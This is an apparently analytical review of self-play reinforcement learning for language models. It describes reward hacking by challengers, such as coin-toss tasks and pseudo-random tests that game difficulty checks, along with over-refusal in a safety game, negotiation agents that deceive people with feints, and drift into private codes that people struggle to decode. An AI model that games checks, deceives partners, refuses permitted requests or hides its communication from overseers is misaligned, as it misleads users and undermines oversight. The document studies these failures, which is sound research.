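Small advantages can add up to a large one. Training from step 0 to step 384 spans 24 intervals of 16 steps. If each version beat the one from 16 steps earlier 51.7% of the time, and if these advantages accumulated as they do in a chess rating system, the final version would beat the first about 84% of the time.

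That second "if" assumes that a player that beats its latest predecessor should also beat all the earlier ones, an assumption that *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) identifies in self-play. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If a player starts by always choosing rock, the next version beats it by always choosing paper, the one after that switches to scissors, and the third returns to rock. The player is back to its original strategy after three updates, even though each version beat the one before it.

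*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess or TicTacToe. When some information is hidden, as in Kuhn Poker and Adversarial Taboo, self-play can cycle through strategies and produce a player that is easy to exploit.

In SPIRAL, the first player's share of self-play wins rose from 42.7% before training to 62.4% at step 400. The results don't show whether this rise came from better play, which could favor the first player because moving first is an advantage in TicTacToe, or from a shared weakness in the second role.

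Tests against outside opponents are more informative. Yuan and colleagues had their models play 1,000 competitive games against strong opponents that used either tree search or equilibrium strategies. Their model improved by 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game that it had not practised. Liu and colleagues tested their models on enlarged versions of their own games. On five-card Kuhn Poker, the self-play model scored 50.1%, compared with 21.9% for the untrained model and 28.6% for one that had imitated expert play. Both results suggest that the models learned something more general than one opponent's habits.

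Even an equilibrium opponent can fail to expose faults. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against one who plays the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random, but would lose to an opponent who noticed the pattern.

### When the rules contain a reply

For adaptation to correct a shortcut, the opponent needs a move that makes the shortcut lose, or at least do worse than the intended play. Write u(s, o) for a player's expected payoff from strategy s against opponent o. A learning opponent pushes the player from a shortcut σ back towards intended play h only if training leads to an opponent for which

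u(h, o) > u(σ, o).

Kuhn Poker often meets this condition. Suppose a player bets with every card. An opponent can call with the king and win 2 chips, call with the queen and break even on average, and fold the jack for a loss of 1. The opponent then earns an average of (2 + 0 − 1) / 3, or a third of a chip, per hand. The player would do better by betting more selectively, which is what the game is meant to teach.

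In hide-and-seek, competing opponents corrected box surfing but not running away. According to Packt, a publisher that summarised the project's findings, hiders would in rare cases pick up a box and run off with it endlessly unless the designers penalised them for leaving the area. Baker and colleagues corrected this themselves with a penalty of −10, ten times the size of the ordinary reward for staying hidden.

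In Adversarial Taboo, whether the attacker corrects the defender's evasion depends on whether the defender eventually guesses. If the defender stalls and then trusts the clues, the attacker can win by misleading it into a wrong guess, for instance by describing a panda in words that suggest a zebra. But the defender can respond by trusting the clues less or by not guessing, and it can do either without answering properly.

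If the defender stalls and never guesses, the attacker can get at most a tie. The attacker could try offering clues only in return for proper answers, but the game is zero-sum, so unless the exchange is exactly even, one player would do better by saying nothing useful.

SPAG's training method makes correction even harder because it discards ties. An attacker can withhold clues to keep a stalling defender from winning, but it gets no credit for the resulting tie. SPIRAL's baselines would give it some. If the defender stalls and then guesses correctly 70% of the time, losing the rest, the attacker's baseline is about −0.4 and a tie counts for about 0.38. Even with that credit, an attacker that learns to withhold clues gives the defender no reason to talk.

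The table applies the condition to these shortcuts and some others. The two hide-and-seek entries come from experiments, and the rest follow from the rules.

| Game | Shortcut | Reply that makes it lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide-and-seek | Surfing on a box | Lock the boxes first, if there is time |
| Hide-and-seek | Running out of the play area | None that the designers relied on; they added a penalty |
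| TicTacToe | Hoping the opponent misses a threat | Block the line |
| Kuhn Poker | Betting on every card | Call with a king or queen |
| Simple Negotiation | Refusing every trade | None, if the winner is whoever gains more by trading |
| Adversarial Taboo | Stalling, then trusting the clues | Give misleading clues |
| Adversarial Taboo | Stalling and never guessing | None |
| Any game with a program as referee | Using a wording that the program misses | Often none; the opponent can copy it |

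The opponent also has to find the winning reply. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against KataGo, a Go program that had become superhuman through self-play. The attackers won more than 97% of their games without playing Go well, by luring KataGo into serious blunders. People could learn the method and use it themselves. These winning replies had always been legal, but KataGo had not learned to guard against them through self-play, presumably because its copies shared the same blind spot. The weakness remained even after further training designed to remove it.

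Language models have had far fewer chances to find such replies through play. SPAG's three rounds come to about 150,000 games, and a full SPIRAL run uses 51,200 samples, while the hiders and seekers needed hundreds of millions of games to discover box surfing. The comparison is rough because language models start with a great deal of knowledge that the hide-and-seek agents lacked. Liu and colleagues report seeing no significant reward hacking in SPIRAL but warn that a repetitive, degenerate strategy could still emerge in more complex games.

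## The case that competition exploits a badly written goal

The opposing argument is that self-play searches for whatever earns the most reward under the rules as written. If a player can earn that reward without the intended skill, more training moves the player away from the skill, and a stronger opponent can speed this up.

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker that improves at the skill its designers wanted it to learn can give the defender more reason to stall. In the earlier worked example, the expected payoff was 0.4 for a stalling defender and 0.134 for one that answered properly. Suppose the attacker's clues stay just as good, but it gets better at drawing the word out, which raises the defender's risk of saying it from 10% to 25% per proper answer. A defender that answers properly then survives both turns with probability 0.56, and its expected payoff falls to −0.21, while a stalling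 defender still gets 0.4.

The argument is strongest for games in which a challenger sets tasks and a solver answers them. The challenger can choose tasks that increase its own reward, whether or not the solver learns anything from them.

### How a challenger earns its reward

Designers want tasks that teach the solver something. Many systems compute the advantage by comparing the solver's attempts at the same task, so a task that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong produces no update. Designers have no direct measure of how much a task teaches, so they reward the challenger for difficulty, which they estimate by having the solver attempt the task several times.

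Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, apply this idea to programming. One model plays both roles. As challenger, it receives a working codebase, breaks something in it, and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As solver, it receives the broken code along with the missing test requirements and tries to repair it. Each attempt earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. If a fraction s of eight attempts succeeds, the challenger earns

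1 − 1.8s if 0 < s < 1, and −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1.

It earns −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic checks, for example because it doesn't make enough tests fail.

Other systems use different formulas to reward difficulty. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares several, including those of Absolute Zero, which generates its own coding tasks, and R-Zero, which generates its own reasoning questions. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask and answer questions about long documents. The table applies each formula to a task that the solver attempts eight times and omits penalties for repetition or bad formatting.

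| Challenger's reward | 0 of 8 solved | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SPELL | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Wei and colleagues | −0.80 | 0.78 | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.80 |

The last row seems to favour bugs that the solver almost never fixes. But a bug that it fixes once in a hundred attempts will usually survive all eight, and the challenger then loses 0.8. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the challenger's expected reward is

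1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)⁸].

The expected difficulty reward is −0.68 at a solve rate of p = 0.01 and 0.09 at p = 0.5, with a peak of 0.37 at about p = 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the ideal solve rate at around 0.2. A challenger that can reliably produce tasks with this solve rate cannot increase its difficulty reward further, whatever the tasks are about.

### A coin toss as a task

Suppose a challenger's reward peaks at a solve rate, s, of 50%, as in R-Zero, and the challenger can use a random number generator. It asks the solver to guess how a coin will land, and a program tosses a new coin for every attempt. The solver is right half the time on average, whatever it answers. Because the number of correct guesses in eight attempts varies, the challenger's reward under R-Zero's formula, 1 − 2|s − ½|, averages 0.73 out of a maximum of 1.

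The coin toss earns the challenger an average of 0.73 for as long as training lasts, and no genuine task with a fixed chance of success can beat that. A problem that the solver gets right half the time also earns 0.73, but only until the solver improves. Once the solver is right 80% of the time, the same problem earns 0.39, and the challenger has to find another.

The solver learns nothing from these games. Some guesses earn a reward and others don't, so the algorithm still changes the model's weights. But the changes are noise, because nothing the solver wrote affected the result.

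The challenger needs a new toss for each attempt. If it tossed the coin once and recorded the answer, a solver that always answered "heads" would get all eight attempts right or all eight wrong, and the challenger would earn 0. But the solver has no incentive to always give the same answer, since it would also be right half the time on average if it varied its guesses.

In R-Zero, the challenger may not even need a coin, because the system has no answer key and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose a question has no correct answer and the solver picks between two possibilities at random. The more common choice gets 64% of the votes on average, and the challenger's average reward is again 0.73. This trick is less durable, because rewarding the solver for agreeing with its own majority should gradually make its guesses more consistent.

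Yang and colleagues argue that SPELL's reward suppresses questions with wrong reference answers, because the solver will nearly always fail them or nearly always match the mistake. The argument makes sense for open questions but not for questions with two options, where guessing produces the ideal 50% success rate. A separate rule in SPELL gives better protection. The solver first tries each question once without seeing the documents, and if it succeeds, the challenger receives −0.5 and the system discards the question. A two-option question that the solver can only guess at would fail this check half the time, which cuts its average reward from 0.68 to 0.09.

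### The dominant challenger and the tunnel-vision challenger

Wei and colleagues show how a challenger that writes software tests could build the coin toss into them. It can include a test that passes at random with the ideal probability, regardless of the code. If the designers required every test to give the same result each time it runs on the same code, the challenger could compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the solution. Each solution would then always get the same result, but different solutions would get unrelated ones. If the designers also required the original code to pass, the challenger could make the test detect that code and pass it.

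Fixing the tests in advance wouldn't close the loophole either, because the challenger could put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver could never find the cause.

Wei and colleagues call this player a dominant challenger because it gets its ideal solve rate whatever the solver does. They qualify the term in a footnote on the scrambled codebase, where the solver could still lower the rate by damaging the code further. But the solver has no incentive to, so its best response is to leave the code unchanged.

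A dominant challenger has to be able to write more or less arbitrary programs, but the tunnel-vision challenger needs only one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust. For example, it can set long multiplications and add digits whenever the solver improves. The solver gets better at multiplication until it reaches a limit, and it never practises anything else.

The challenger can also chain tasks and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver gets each task right 90% of the time, it solves a chain of 13 about 25% of the time. If the solver improves to 95% per task, the challenger can restore roughly the same solve rate by extending the chain to 26.

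Tunnel vision seems more likely than the pseudo-random test to arise in training. Adding a digit to a multiplication is a small change that can earn more reward immediately, so reinforcement learning can find it by trial and error. The pseudo-random test earns no reward until all its parts work. Wei and colleagues themselves say that even a superintelligent challenger might not devise such a strategy if it were unaware of its own situation.

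They conclude that designers should not want this kind of self-play to explore the rules fully. They recommend basing the challenger's tasks on large, varied real data, such as existing codebases, and keeping the challenger close to its original instructions. The challenger can still learn to pass the automatic checks and to judge difficulty somewhat better. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the training stays grounded in current human language.

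The paper's training run was fairly short, at 150 steps, and the model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real software problems. The paper does not report a dominant challenger, but when the prompt simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code, or to undo changes from the project's history, produced more useful bugs.

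The one-line bugs are weak evidence that the challenger was exploiting its reward. The challenger would have lost 0.8 in reward for each bug that the solver fixed every time. The model may have had a tendency to make small edits that training did not overcome.

Another of their experiments suggests that the incentive to control difficulty had little effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the difficulty reward with a flat reward of 1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, the trained models did almost as well. The researchers suspect that a solve rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy for the challenger to learn which features make a bug hard. If so, the noise limits both the benefit of the difficulty reward and its exploitation, and a longer run with more attempts per task could increase both.

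### Repetition and padding in practice

In exploratory experiments for SPELL, Yang and colleagues found that their challenger, which they call the questioner, tended to ask similar, trivial questions about the same document. They describe this as a form of reward hacking and attribute it to the questioner maximising the solver's success rate.

That explanation doesn't fit the published reward, which gives the questioner nothing for a question that the solver always gets right. The repetition is easier to explain because the formula scores each question separately, so a fourth version of a good question earns as much as the first if the solver still gets it right about half the time.

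To counter the repetition, Yang and colleagues added a history memory. It keeps the three most recent solvable questions about a set of documents, with their answers and source passages. The questioner receives these along with newly chosen documents and a prompt to write a new, harder question. The memory changes the questioner's input but not its reward formula.

To test the memory, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without it and averaged the results on long-document tests:

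| Version | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 38.2 |
| Full SPELL | 47.2 |
| No history memory | 44.3 |
| Questioner not updated | 42.6 |

Without the memory, the difficulty of the questions also varied erratically. Repetition may not account for all of the 2.9-point loss, since removing the memory also removes earlier documents from the questioner's prompt. The last row is evidence against the strongest form of the argument. If training on the difficulty reward had mainly taught the questioner to exploit it, freezing the questioner should have helped, but it lowered the score by 4.6 points.

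Yu and colleagues describe two ways in which such systems go wrong. In concept drift, the model reinforces its own biases and moves away from what is true or meaningful. In diversity collapse, its questions converge on familiar kinds. They measured diversity collapse while training R-Zero, and a score for the variety of word pairs in its questions fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps.

The variety score then rose again, but the questions were also getting much longer, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. Yu and colleagues interpret the added length as reward hacking, in which the challenger pads its questions to make them look varied or difficult. The questions did become harder for a fixed model to answer, but they attribute this mainly to length rather than deeper reasoning, though they don't report comparing questions of equal length.

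Their remedy, R-Few, adds a small amount of human material, either 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The challenger sees zero to five of these examples before writing each question. The solver trains on both human and invented questions of middling difficulty, with more weight on the human ones. Question length and variety then stayed stable.

Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.9 on nine reasoning benchmarks. Training it with R-Zero raised the average to 53.7, while R-Few raised it to 55.1 with 1% of the human data and 56.7 with 5%. A model trained on all the human data scored 56.0. For the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, the averages were 48.2 with R-Zero, 50.7 with R-Few using 5% of the human data, and 54.3 for the model trained on all of it.

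R-Zero's score therefore rose even as its questions became repetitive and padded. A challenger can exploit its reward while the solver still learns something useful. R-Few's solver practises on the human questions directly, so its higher scores don't come purely from more varied questions. Training the challenger helped, as it did in SPELL. Without that training, R-Few's average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 in mathematics and from 38.9 to 37.4 in general reasoning.

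### A defender that refuses too much

In the safety game in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, the defender can exploit the reward by refusing every request, which is a perfect strategy if only safety counts. The game has no challenger that is rewarded for setting tasks of medium difficulty.

The researchers prove that the defender's reply to any prompt is safe once both players reach an equilibrium. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which would score at least 0, so the players could not have been at an equilibrium. A defender that refused every prompt would also satisfy the proof's conclusion.

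Half the starting prompts are harmless. The defender gains reward for a safe reply and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. For both rewards, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so it can win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. The attacker also gains reward for keeping harmless prompts harmless when it rewrites them.

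If each part is worth 1, a defender that refuses everything earns the maximum of 2 per prompt when all the prompts are harmful. When half are harmless, it earns an average of 1, while a defender that judges every request correctly earns 2.

The new reward makes refusing everything a poor strategy, but it still favours refusing in doubtful cases. Suppose the defender thinks a request is harmful with probability q and must either refuse or answer in full. Refusing earns 2q on average. Answering earns 2 − 4q, because a harmful answer loses on both parts of the reward. Refusing is better whenever q is above one third, so the defender should refuse even some requests that are probably harmless. Other positive weights on the two parts change this threshold but always leave it below one half.

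The results fit a mild version of this. The researchers measured how often models answered harmless requests that looked suspicious:

| Model | Before training | After full training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed | 99.2% | 80.6% |

On a separate test of plain harmless requests, the first two models answered slightly more often after training than before.

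The reward for answering harmless requests was not always enough to keep the models answering them. When the researchers trained the two Llama models without private written reasoning before each reply, the models answered only 52.8% and 47.0% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. The researchers credit the reasoning with bringing these figures back up to 93.6% and 80.6%. But the full method also trains on ordinary instruction-following examples, which may account for part of the recovery.

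A comparison using Qwen2.5-14B better isolates the effect of the learning attacker, which made the defender considerably safer but a little more likely to refuse harmless requests. Without those ordinary examples, a model trained by self-play answered 95.5% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests, while one trained only as a defender on a fixed set of prompts answered 98.3%. On one test of disguised harmful requests, the self-play model gave harmful replies to 27.2%, and the defender-only model to 51.4%.

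Safety training without self-play can also make a model refuse too much. The researchers tested latent adversarial training, which uses no competing language model. It reduced Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with plain harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4%.

### How far better rules would help

A defender of self-play could reply that challengers and solvers aren't true opponents, because the challenger's goal is for the solver to succeed some of the time. Wei and colleagues also draw this distinction. They expect extensive self-play to lead to superhuman play in zero-sum games such as Go and chess, and direct their warning at the challenger-solver game. Their random tests have no equivalent in Kuhn Poker, where neither player can rewrite the rules that decide who wins.

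Making the challenger's game zero-sum would not solve the problem. In the software game, the solver's average reward is 2s − 1 and the challenger's is 1 − 1.8s, so the two add up to only 0.2s. The game departs most from zero-sum when nobody can fix the bug, because both players then lose. If the designers removed that exception and gave the challenger exactly what the solver lost, the challenger's best strategy would be to set impossible tasks.

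Making a game zero-sum does not ensure that winning requires the intended skill. Adversarial Taboo is zero-sum, but its rules still allow an equilibrium in which neither player says anything informative.

Another fair reply is that these games had poor rules, which designers can improve. A memory of three questions countered SPELL's repetition, and a small share of human questions kept R-Few's challenger from padding. In the safety game, adding harmless requests let the attacker punish blanket refusal, so competition could then work against that shortcut. But in each case people had to recognise the problem and change the game.

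A repaired reward also has to keep working as training continues. R-Zero penalised duplicate questions, and its challenger's questions later grew longer. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the penalty caused this padding, but padding can make similar questions overlap less.

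## Whether the players keep speaking human language

R-Zero's padded questions were at least in ordinary English, but an outcome reward doesn't guarantee that, because it depends on who wins and not on whether a person could follow the conversation. Researchers call it language drift when agents training on a game's reward lose ordinary human usage or meaning. A model that wins through a private code has learned little of use elsewhere, since nobody else understands the code.

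### How a private code can earn full reward

Suppose a speaker sees either a hat or a ball and says one word, and a listener then picks the object it thinks the speaker saw. Both earn 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the speaker says "ball" for every hat and "hat" for every ball, and the listener swaps the words back, they earn 1 every time, just as they would in English. With ten objects and ten words, English is one of more than 3.6 million one-to-one codes that earn the full reward.

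Whether training moves the players away from English depends on where they start. Let the speaker use both words in their ordinary sense with probability a, and let the listener understand them that way with probability b. They succeed with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The speaker does better by raising a when b is above one half, and by lowering a when b is below one half. The listener does better by adjusting b in the same way, depending on a. When a and b both start at 0.95, as they might for language models using common words, the reward pushes the players further towards English. When both start near 0.5, which is more plausible for a rare word or an unfamiliar format, the code they settle on depends on chance. The formula leaves out any penalty for longer messages, which could favour shorter codes over English.

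Players also need some shared interest to develop a private code. In a zero-sum game, they have no reason to help each other understand, so their words are more likely to stop carrying information than to take on new meanings. Cooperative games and negotiations, in which both players lose out if they fail to agree, give them more reason to develop a code.

### Grammar, meaning and sincerity

Language can drift in three ways, and each needs a different check:

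| What is lost | Invented example | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | "Hat hat me me me" | Reading the message |
| Ordinary meaning | "I'd like the hat", from a player who wants the ball | Comparing the message with what the partner does |
| Sincerity | "I really need the hat", from a player to whom hats are worth nothing | Comparing the message with what the player knows |

Insincere speech is very different from a private code, because it misleads only if the listener takes the words in their ordinary sense. The evasive replies in Adversarial Taboo also leave grammar and meaning intact. For example, a player who already knows the word may ask, "Could I have another hint?"

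Players can give sentences new meanings even when every sentence is fluent and true. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. In one experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the correct picture. It once chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one. The two had trained together and had apparently attached some extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the image.

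When training changed only how the speaker chose captions, its partner succeeded in 88% of rounds and people succeeded in 92%. When training also changed both agents' vision networks, the partner's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. A grammar check would not have detected this drop, because people had written every caption.

### Early experiments on negotiation and invented codes

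For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 written negotiations between people. In each one, two players divided five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both scored 0 if they failed to agree. The researchers trained small neural networks to imitate these conversations, then improved one negotiator by reinforcement learning against another.

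The researchers updated only one of the two negotiators, because updating both had led to "divergence from human language". The other remained a fixed imitation of the people in the data. This is like holding b close to 1 in the hat-and-ball game, so that a speaker who swaps the words fails. After every four reinforcement-learning updates, they also made one update on the human conversations.

The trained negotiator beat its fixed partner by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people it scored 4.3 to their 5.0, slightly worse than the imitation model's 4.7. It reached a deal with people in 67% of games, compared with 77% for the imitation model. Negotiators trained for reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the fixed partner than on people, who often walked away. Keeping the partner fixed therefore kept the language fairly stable, but it left a weakness that the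 negotiator could exploit.

Some of the negotiators' fluent English was insincere. In one game, the agent also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation. The two hats were worth 5 points each to it, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. It asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books as if this were a compromise and took the full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues describe numerous such cases and say that nobody designed the agents to deceive.

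Agents with this kind of planning also opened messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. In the human conversations, such openings usually came at the end of a negotiation. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to predict acceptance after these words, and so used them to get a partner to agree without agreeing to the partner's offer.

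Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, gave their agents no human language at all, to find out what a shared reward would produce by itself. An answerer saw one of 64 objects, which differed in colour, style and shape. An asker had to find out two of these attributes in two rounds, with one symbol for each question and each answer. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and solved those perfectly under every version of the rules, but their codes worked much less well for new objects:

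| Symbols available | Both attributes right on new objects | The code they developed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 for each agent | 25.6% | The answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own code name |
| 3 for the asker, 12 for the answerer | 38.5% | The answerer's symbols changed meaning between rounds |
| 3 for the asker, 4 for the answerer, which had no memory | 74.4% | Each question symbol stood for one attribute, and answers to it had a fixed meaning |

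The second version has exactly one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each value, but the agents still found a different code that earned just as much reward as a sensible language would. They used symbols consistently only after the researchers removed the answerer's memory and most of its symbols. Because these agents started without a language, the experiment shows that the reward alone was not enough to produce a consistent one, but it doesn't measure how fast a trained language model would drift from human language.

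### Seeded iterated learning

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy for language drift on agents that started with human language. One agent translated a French sentence into English, and a second translated the English into German. The reward depended only on the German. Researchers could measure drift by comparing the intermediate English with human translations using BLEU, which scores overlapping words and phrases.

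With the game reward alone, the German score rose by 11.3 points from 15.7, while the English score fell by 10.2 points from 29.4. The English sentences became ungrammatical and repetitive, and included non-words such as "acacgame". Limiting sentence length slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Seeded iterated learning interrupts this process by repeatedly passing the language on to a less drifted copy:

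1. Copy the current pair of agents, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the game for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher that writes English translate a set of French sentences, and train the student writer briefly to imitate the results.
4. Let the student that reads English practise with the new student writer.
5. Start again from step 1 with the new students.

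The idea is that a student with little time to imitate picks up the teacher's regular patterns and misses its oddities. The measurements support this, because in most rounds a separate language model rated the student's English as more natural than the teacher's. The German score rose by 12.6 points, more than with the game reward alone, and the English score did not fall.

Mixing human translations into training also stopped the drift, but only at a weight that limited the German score. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, later reported that agents trained with this mixing could collapse late in training, while agents trained by seeded iterated learning got worse at predicting real human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

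The remedy works only while it continues. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and went on with ordinary game training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising. They also tested it only in cooperative games, where nobody gains by misleading a partner. It might not remove an insincere habit, because such a habit can be regular, and a student would presumably copy "Could I have another hint?" more easily than most sentences.

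### Large language models

Modern language models train on far more human text before self-play than any of these agents did. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used the game of books, hats and balls with GPT-3.5, and this time both players learned. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself and then trained on the conversations that scored above average.

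They changed the players' incentives with one number, λ. If the items a player receives are worth X to it, and the other player's items are worth Y to that player, the first player's reward is

X + λY.

Setting λ to 1 makes the game cooperative, 0 gives the original mixed game, and −1 makes it strictly competitive. The researchers also collected 1,175 games between models and people for the cooperative and mixed versions. The table gives average scores before training and the best scores reported after it:

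| Version | Against itself | With people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Mixed | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

The models' scores rose with people as well as in self-play. A private code would have raised only the self-play scores, so the models had clearly kept a usable form of English. In the mixed game, conversations became shorter and their vocabulary shrank, while in the cooperative game conversations grew longer and their vocabulary did not shrink. The cooperative scores with people peaked and began to fall before the tenth round, which could be an early sign that the models were overfitting to copies of themselves.

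The models also became more consistent. GPT-4 checked for messages that misstated a player's values, proposed an impossible split or contradicted an agreement. In the mixed game, the share of such messages fell from 27% to 6%. This count combines lies with mistakes, so a large drop in mistakes could hide a small rise in lies. It would also miss the feint that Lewis and colleagues described, because a player who asks for a worthless book makes no false claim about its value.

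Most of the improvement came from completing deals more often. When Liao and colleagues left out games that ended without a deal, the models' scores in games with people no longer rose with training. The models had learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, but these scores don't show that they had learned to bargain better.

In the strictly competitive version, the model developed a private convention. Each player was supposed to end the game by writing down the items it would take itself, but the model learned to write down what its opponent should take. Suppose the players agree that the first gets three books and the second gets two hats. If both invert their proposals, the first writes "two hats" and the second writes "three books". Together these still make up the full collection, so the program accepts the deal. If the second player is a person following the instructions,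 both players write "two hats" and the deal fails. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without agreement.

Liao and colleagues attribute this to the small number of games that ended in a deal, which let a few odd successes dominate the training data. Their selection rule probably contributed too. To get enough examples, they also kept games that scored zero if the players had reached a valid deal. This gave players who were meant to compete a shared interest in making matching proposals, using any convention that worked.

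### Newer evidence of drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models that solve mathematics problems alone and are rewarded only for the final answer. The incentive is similar to the one in self-play, because the same model writes the reasoning and then reads it to produce the answer. The paper defines language drift as the average KL divergence of the model from human language, and proves that training on the outcome sets no upper limit on it, unlike supervised training on a fixed set of examples.

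Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. This result is weaker than it sounds, because under this definition drift can grow without limit even if the model's reasoning stays perfectly readable. For example, people occasionally get 2 + 2 wrong, so a model drifts further and further as it approaches certainty that the answer is 4. They accept that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, familiar-looking reasoning followed by correct answers would mean that the reasoning had changed its meaning.

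One set of experiments used three small pretrained models on school mathematics. Other models read part of the written reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it would reach. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder for those models to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on written solutions, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen could already correctly answer about 61% of the problems, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma.

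Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour rather than use abilities it already has. They compared only three models, so other differences between the models could also explain the pattern. Llama and Gemma models trained from different random seeds also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than copies trained on written solutions did, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. Two players that share weights would drift together, so their success in the game would not reveal the drift.

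Much larger models can develop private language without further training. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes agents built on GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 that exchanged messages over several rounds, with a limit of either 150 or 2,000 characters. Each character used up one second. The paper reports systematic language that went beyond abbreviation, and argues that most people would struggle to decode messages from the successful runs. The agents ran on finished commercial models, so the conventions presumably formed in the conversation and not in the models' weights.

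Pretraining therefore seems to slow drift rather than remove it. The players start close to English, where the reward may be enough to keep common words stable. Pretraining protects less when a convention is unfamiliar, as in Liao and colleagues' proposals, or when ordinary English takes extra time. None of these experiments followed a large model through a long run of self-play on a language game, so the speed of drift in that setting is unknown. Because a program cannot easily check the quality of free text, Wei and colleagues gave the solver in their software game tests instead of written bug reports, which avoided part of the problem.

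### Why a KL penalty protects grammar better than sincerity

A KL penalty makes a reply expensive if the reference model would rarely give it. If the reference model gives some kind of reply with probability q, a model that always gives that kind of reply pays at least

β × ln(1/q)

each time. The table applies this to some invented probabilities, with β set to 0.02:

| Kind of reply | Probability under the reference model | Cost per reply |
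| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for another hint | 1 in 20 | 0.06 |
| An unusual but informative answer | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| Gibberish | 1 in a trillion | 0.55 |

In the earlier example from Adversarial Taboo, stalling twice earned about 0.27 more than answering properly twice. Two requests for hints would incur 0.12 in penalties, so stalling would still be profitable. Two gibberish replies would incur 1.11, far more than they could gain. The penalty for the unusual, informative answer would also be more than twice the penalty for the empty one. Raising β to 0.05 would make constant stalling unprofitable, but it would increase the penalty for the informative answer in the same proportion.

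An evasive reply incurs only a small KL penalty because polite requests for clarification are already common in ordinary conversation. SPAG also renews its reference model every round, so the penalty would shrink as stalling became more common. Once half of the reference model's replies were stalls, the penalty for each one would be about 0.014 at the same β.

The penalty can discourage some insincerity, because the reference model also receives the player's private information. Lewis and colleagues expected deceptive messages to be improbable under their imitation model, since the people in their data were generally honest. But asking for a book that is worthless to the player departs only slightly from honest bargaining, and the points gained can easily outweigh the penalty.

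Lazaridou and colleagues measured how much a KL penalty protects in their picture game. Their speaker began as a captioning model and then trained on the game's reward together with its listener. In the table, a log-probability closer to zero means more natural English, and guessing would succeed half the time:

| Speaker | Log-probability of its messages | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
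| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before game training | −8.6 | 77% | 78% |
| After training without a KL penalty | −442 | 82% | 62% |
| After training with a KL penalty | −11.8 | 79% | 69% |

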